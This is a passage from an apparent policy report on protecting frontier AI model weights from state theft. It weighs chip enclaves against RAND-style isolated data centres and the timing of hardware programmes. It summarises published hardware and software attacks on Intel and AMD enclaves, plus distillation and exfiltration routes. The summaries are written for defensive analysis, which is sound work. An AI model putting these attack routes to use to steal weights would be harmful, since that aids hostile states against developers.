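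The wait could be longer than a year for a feature that needs a new architecture, such as a redesigned memory controller. Hopper went on sale in late 2022 and Rubin, two generations later, in autumn 2026, so Nvidia's architectures have arrived about every two years. *Nvidia durmuyor*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, says the next, Feynman, should enter volume production in the second half of 2028. If a major change takes three years, Nvidia began designing Feynman in about 2025, and a programme launched in 2027 would probably be too late to influence it.

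The value of a saved year therefore depends on when work starts. Suppose Nvidia keeps to its two-year schedule and releases new architectures in autumn 2028, 2030 and 2032. If work on a feature starts in January 2027, it is ready in January 2031 without incentives, too late for the 2030 chip, so it ships in 2032. With incentives, it is ready in January 2030 and ships that autumn, two years sooner. If work starts a year later, the feature ships in autumn 2032 with or without incentives.

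Officials can't time a programme this precisely without knowing a vendor's confidential schedule, and even that may change. In July 2026 Nvidia said its plans were intact, but Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that its chief executive had not addressed rumours of a delay to the Kyber rack from 2027 to 2028. A delay like that would add as much time as the incentives in the example save, although it might give engineers longer to add a feature.

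### Are AI tools speeding up chip design?

AI tools probably shorten some steps, but there is little public evidence that they have shortened the whole process. In the best-known claim, Google engineers reported in 2021 that a machine learning system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job they said took people months. Other chip design researchers disputed how well the system compared with existing tools. Even if Google was right, arranging blocks is only one part of design, and the vendor still has to verify the chip and have a factory make it.

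Product schedules aren't obviously getting shorter either. The expected gap between Rubin and Feynman is about two years, the same as the average gap between Nvidia's architectures since Hopper. This is weak evidence, because a vendor whose engineers work faster may design a more complicated chip instead of releasing a similar one sooner. For enclaves, faster verification would help most, since engineers could then check a late security change before the freeze instead of postponing it to the next generation.

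### When strong protection could be ready

RAND (2024) suggested five years for the hardest defences, which would mean 2029, but it was illustrating the scale of the problem, not forecasting a date. It also doubted that anyone would do the work without being asked. Its SL5 benchmark leaves out measures that require novel research, so most of the five years would presumably go on engineering, where funding and firm orders can help.

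Nevo's IFP essay proposes an effort lasting two to three years. That is not a more optimistic forecast, and the essay's minimum for hardware research, TRL 5, is short of a finished product. If a vendor then needed three years to go from design to rollout, the whole process would take five or six years, unless the vendor started designing before the research ended.

The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that this "requires starting now". In the illustrative calculation, a feature that a vendor starts on in January 2027 goes on sale in January 2030 with incentives and January 2031 without them, so both dates miss the target. The target could still be realistic for protection that vendors are already designing, or that engineers can add around existing chips. A wholly new enclave is much less likely to meet it. The CHERI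 programme took about seven years from its first funding to its first reported orders, so it would be unwise to assume that a new enclave will go to plan.

### When a year would matter

Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 will matter most when an AI company is close to automating its own research. Anyone who stole that company's model could use it to build better ones. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that on the default path, this point will probably come before SL5 security does.

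The companies building these models expect automated AI research soon. The task force's draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. Both companies know their own progress best, but they also benefit when investors believe such forecasts. Others expect much slower progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That milestone is more demanding than automated AI research, and the survey is now three years old, but it shows how widely informed opinion has differed.

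| If automated AI research arrives in | Value of having the new chip in January 2030 instead of January 2031 |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Too late for the first such models, but a year's more protection for their successors |
| 2030 | Protection could be in place at the time instead of a year late |
| The 2040s | Small, because vendors have several more product cycles in which to catch up |

The saved year therefore matters most to someone who thinks 2030 is a likely date. Someone who gives that date a 10 per cent chance should expect the incentives to bring protection in time, rather than late, about one time in ten. That could still justify spending a few hundred million dollars, given the harm a stolen model might cause, but it does not show that incentives would probably secure AI in time.

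Anyone who expects automated research by 2028 should first fund software for existing enclaves, cases for existing servers and independent testing, because a chip that nobody has started designing won't arrive by then. The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. No vendor can design and make a new accelerator in that time, so developers would have to install the right chips before knowing whether they would need them.

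## Would enclaves stop a state from stealing model weights?

Today's enclaves would probably not stop a state whose agents can reach the machine. Since autumn 2025, university researchers have broken the server enclaves of both Intel and AMD with equipment that costs $1,000 or less, and neither company has a fix for the chips already in use. These attacks are the best evidence for the view that public money should go first to other protections, such as guarded buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff.

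### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

A server's processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and an enclave encrypts what it stores there. Four of the attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and records or interferes with the traffic. The other three require only control over the server's software. A cloud provider's administrators have that control, as does anyone who takes over their accounts. SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. A dash means no confirmed response.

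| Attack | What failed | What the attacker needs | Products affected | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of memory | Physical access; up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Secrecy of memory | Physical access; about $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Secrecy of memory; attestation | Physical access and control of software; under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia's GPU attestation indirectly | Out of scope |
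| Fabricked (April 2026) | Isolation from the host; attestation | Control of software | AMD SEV-SNP | — |
| TDXRay (2026) | Secrecy of memory access patterns | Control of software | Intel TDX | Intel: —; AMD calls such side channels out of scope |
| Mior (September 2026) | Isolation from the host; attestation | Control of software | AMD SEV-SNP | — |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Assurance that memory is up to date; attestation on TDX | Brief physical access and control of software; under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP less severely | Out of scope |

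The interposer attacks exploit two shortcuts in the way Intel and AMD encrypt server memory. First, the same data in the same place always looks the same after encryption, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used this weakness on fully updated machines to extract the attestation keys used to prove that an Intel enclave is genuine. Second, the processor never checks whether encrypted data are current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made a server keep using old data, and on Intel TDX could then forge attestation reports.

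*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs resisted the first kind of attack because they varied the encryption with every write. Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Engineers therefore know how to prevent the attack for a small memory, but Chuang and colleagues think that doing so at server scale needs more research. Intel told them that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors, so any fix requires new hardware.

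Intel and AMD say they never promised to stop such attacks. In its announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports similar replies from both companies in September 2026.

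The company that runs a cloud server's software usually controls the hardware too. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, notes that AMD's design treats this same company as untrusted when it runs the software but trusted when it controls the hardware. Such trust is reasonable for a provider with a reputation to protect, but much less so if a foreign state has recruited one of its technicians.

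### Do the attacks reach AI accelerators?

The seven attacks matter for AI even though none of them reads weights directly from a data-centre GPU. Nvidia's enclave has to work with one on the CPU, and the evidence for the whole machine depends on the CPU's evidence, according to *C8s* (2026), a design for managing many protected machines. The CPU's enclave usually handles the unencrypted weights too, so a thief who breaks it may not need to attack the GPU.

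Chuang and colleagues demonstrated part of this. They combined forged Intel evidence with genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running an unprotected chat tool for language models. A key server that accepted such evidence would send the thief the key to the weights. The software the team tested came from Phala, one of the companies behind the recent speed tests of Nvidia's enclaves.

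One broken machine can also expose many others. Secret, a blockchain network, shares a single master key among all its enclaves, and Chuang and colleagues showed that breaking one enclave was enough to get the key. A developer that encrypts every copy of a model with the same key takes a similar risk.

A separate attack from August 2026, GPUThor, does target GPU memory. But TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* describes it as affecting four older Nvidia workstation cards, which use a different type of memory from data-centre GPUs, so the attack is weak evidence about the security of the H100 or Blackwell enclave.

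### How much the attacks prove

The low prices matter less than the headlines suggested. Earlier researchers had put the cost of an interposer set-up at around $170,000, which would deter a hobbyist or a dishonest technician, but not a state. Thiergart and colleagues define an SL5 attack as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. For an attacker like that, the difficult part is getting someone into the building. DDRop is therefore more worrying for its small size and because a technician can install the board in minutes.

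Fabricked and Mior are more serious for enclaves than any of the physical attacks, because enclaves are meant to keep out the host's software. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked gave a malicious cloud host full access to protected memory and worked every time. Five months later, *Mior* (2026) reached a similar result by corrupting the same part of AMD's processors in a new way. Both attacks interfere with how the processor sets up its protection at start-up. Firmware updates can sometimes fix flaws of this kind, but the discovery of two within five months suggests that there may be more.

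*TDXRay* (2026) describes a way for a cloud operator to trace how a protected machine uses its memory. These traces probably reveal more about users' requests than about the weights, because a model reads most of its weights in a similar order whatever their values are. The researchers warned Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in November 2025. AMD has left the fix to its customers, and its security bulletin advises software developers to write programs whose timing doesn't depend on secret data.

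Enclaves also have a weakness in how they connect to the outside world. A customer can verify a genuine enclave and still send data to another machine, according to TU Dresden research reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected products from Meta and Edgeless Systems. Engineers can correct a protocol without a new chip, so the flaw is a better argument for funding standards than for abandoning enclaves.

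### What a working enclave leaves uncovered

Even if an enclave protects the weights perfectly, an attacker can send the model a huge number of questions and train a smaller model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy may be weaker than the original, but making it doesn't require the weights. In its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), NIST asks data centres to try to detect such attacks, which means watching how customers behave.

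A state can also steal the credentials of engineers who approve software and use them to approve a program that copies the weights. Attestation will then confirm that the approved program is running. A bug in approved software can let a state copy the weights without causing attestation to fail.

An enclave also does not protect what is stored elsewhere. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. She was even more worried about algorithmic secrets, the discoveries that make training cheaper or models better, because a few lines of code can reveal one. A Google engineer had recently left with more than 500 documents about chip design, which an enclave would not have prevented.

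Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were then between SL2 and SL3, while RAND's 2024 benchmark first includes enclaves at SL4. If she was right, a typical developer would have gained more from better access controls than from chips with enclaves. Her estimate was informal and is now 18 months old, but it supports putting basic security measures first.

### RAND's isolated data centre

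The isolated sites that RAND proposed in its August 2026 report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, are the main alternative to relying on chips. They use three methods:

- *Strict partitioning.* Engineers divide the site into separate systems, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the weights.
- *One-way data links.* A data diode is a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A site that answers questions needs data to go both ways, so it would use separate links for requests and answers.
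- *Formal methods.* Engineers formally verify the most sensitive components and the rules for passing data between systems, and keep these parts simple enough to make that practical.

A normal data centre starts with general-purpose equipment and adds security controls to it. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, argue that this has "limited upside" against a state. The presentation by Steve Comer, who works at RAND, instead describes removing every step and feature that the site doesn't strictly need.

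Isolation can also protect weights after every other defence has failed, by limiting how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on data leaving any system that holds the weights. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, and each user receives 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. The outgoing link must then carry 200 bytes a second for each user. The table shows how long a thief using the entire link would take to copy the model.

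| Users served at once | Capacity of the outgoing link | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 kilobytes a second | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 200 kilobytes a second | 116 days |
| 1 million | 200 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |

A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights, but would have to leave some capacity for real answers to avoid being discovered. The limit therefore protects a small government service very well but does almost nothing to protect a popular chatbot.

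The other restrictions narrow the market further. RAND recommends its sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Comer and Young's design allows for delays and intermittent service, and has no networking and few staff on site. Most copies of a commercial model's weights would therefore remain outside such sites.

RAND says that such sites "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This is plausible for the components, but RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system is not yet proven. RAND's summary of the report doesn't give a price. The IFP essay's figure of tens of billions of dollars was for full-scale secure data centres. A small site should cost far less in total, though custom engineering and formal proofs would make each unit of computing more expensive than usual.

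The same summary doesn't mention enclaves either, although RAND's 2024 benchmark required them at SL5. If a site built today can meet that level, its walls, guards and one-way links must presumably make up for the security the chips lack.

Thiergart and colleagues combine network and chip protections. Their draft standard uses the term "Weight Enclave" for an isolated part of a network, not a chip feature. It requires these zones to have limited outgoing bandwidth and shielded racks, and it also asks for accelerators with their own memory isolation and tamper protection. They think that even a guarded site benefits from chips that protect against insiders.

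### The defenders' reply

Serious supporters don't claim that an enclave alone would stop a state. Anthropic calls confidential inference "one component" of its effort to secure its models, and Irregular describes enclaves as part of a larger system. Enclaves help by reducing the number of people who could steal the weights. If an enclave works as designed, only the chip vendor, the people who approve the software, and those who can physically tamper with the server could still do so.

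Requiring physical access is a large improvement against remote attacks by a state, because hackers who take over an administrator's account from abroad can't fit an interposer. TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the software as well as physical access, so a cloud provider could make them harder by never giving both to the same employee. A state would then have to recruit two people, or recruit one and also hack the provider.

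Supporters can also read the attacks as an argument for a better design. If only the accelerator could obtain the key, the weights would never appear unencrypted in the CPU's memory, where the interposers work. An attacker would also gain nothing by borrowing evidence from another GPU, provided the key server encrypted its reply so that only the GPU that produced the evidence could read it. Nvidia's Blackwell doesn't work this way, since its isolation still depends on the CPU's enclave. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, the research design from 2024, as evidence that an accelerator can do without the CPU's enclave.

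Vendors can harden chips when customers ask for it. In November 2026, AMD announced a version of its Versal chips with a second layer of silicon bonded to the back. The layer detects physical attacks, and the chip won't start if someone removes the layer. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* notes that two months earlier, AMD had said a similar attack on an older product was outside its threat model. The new chips are for defence systems, networking and finance, where some customers already build such protection themselves. The chips are not made for frontier AI, won't be available as samples until the second half of 2027, and are not tamper-proof, according to AMD. A sensor on the back of a chip wouldn't detect an interposer on a separate memory module.

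The plans for server enclaves are less encouraging. Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server chips and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The article's list of planned additions includes safer connections to devices such as accelerators, better attestation and new cryptography, but no fix for memory encryption. A purchase commitment that required this fix could therefore change what Intel builds.

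In the meantime, users of enclaves have begun to check where a machine is. Some accept only processors they know are in a guarded building, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove that an enclave is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* suggests that an organisation should vouch for its own machines. These measures make physical attacks less likely, but they require users to trust the operator again, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

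### Three settings

Where the weights are decides which approach deserves the money first.

| | Developer's own site | Rented cloud | Data centre abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the building | The developer | The cloud provider | A local operator under another state's laws |
| Likely route for a hostile state | Hacking and recruited staff | The provider's staff or their stolen accounts | The operator itself, with unlimited time |
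| What isolation offers | Strong protection, available soon | Some, if the provider sets aside separate machines | Little, if the guards answer to the attacker |
| What today's enclaves offer | An extra barrier against the developer's administrators | Protection from the provider's software, with recent failures on AMD | Little against the operator |
| First use of public money | Isolation | Testing and repairing enclaves | Tamper resistance |

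A developer can choose the guards, network and entry rules at its own site without waiting for a new chip. Isolation is the better first investment there, but it has a drawback even for a company that never serves the public from the site. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each protected zone to one building and require large transfers between zones to travel on encrypted physical media, which they acknowledge might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

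A developer that rents machines can't redesign the provider's network or vet its staff. An enclave is one of the few protections the developer can check remotely, and it complements the provider's own security. Guards and cameras make it hard to install an interposer, while the enclave is meant to keep out remote administrators. The software attacks on AMD show that enclaves don't yet do this reliably, so they should be tested before they are used more widely.

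An owner whose weights are held abroad in a building it doesn't control needs the chip to protect them, as Jang argues, but whoever controls the building has the time and access that the physical attacks require. NVIDIA promotes its enclaves as a way for a developer to keep exclusive control of its weights on a customer's premises. Their protection may be enough when the customer is a bank bound by a contract, but not when a government can order the operator to open the server. Until tamper-resistant accelerators exist, the safest policy is to keep the most valuable weights out of foreign sites where this could happen.

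### Results that would move each side

Supporters of enclaves should lose confidence if researchers extract weights from a current Nvidia data-centre GPU using software alone. That would undermine the case for enclaves in rented clouds, where they now have the most to offer. A cheap physical attack on memory inside the GPU's own package would similarly weaken hopes of using enclaves abroad, because Nvidia has relied on that packaging to protect the memory instead of encrypting it.

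The sceptics should reconsider if an accelerator that doesn't depend on the CPU's enclave survives several months of physical attack by an independent laboratory. A server processor that checks that the data it reads from memory is current, without losing much speed or capacity, would also address the main weakness that the interposer attacks exposed.

RAND's proposal needs a test too. A pilot site could run a large model for real government users while a skilled team tries to steal it, including by bribing staff and hiding malicious code in updates. If the team fails and the users still find the service useful, there will be a much stronger argument for funding isolation first. If officials keep asking for exceptions, such as a faster link or more frequent updates, the site will gradually become an ordinary data centre, and the security of its weights will again depend on the chips.
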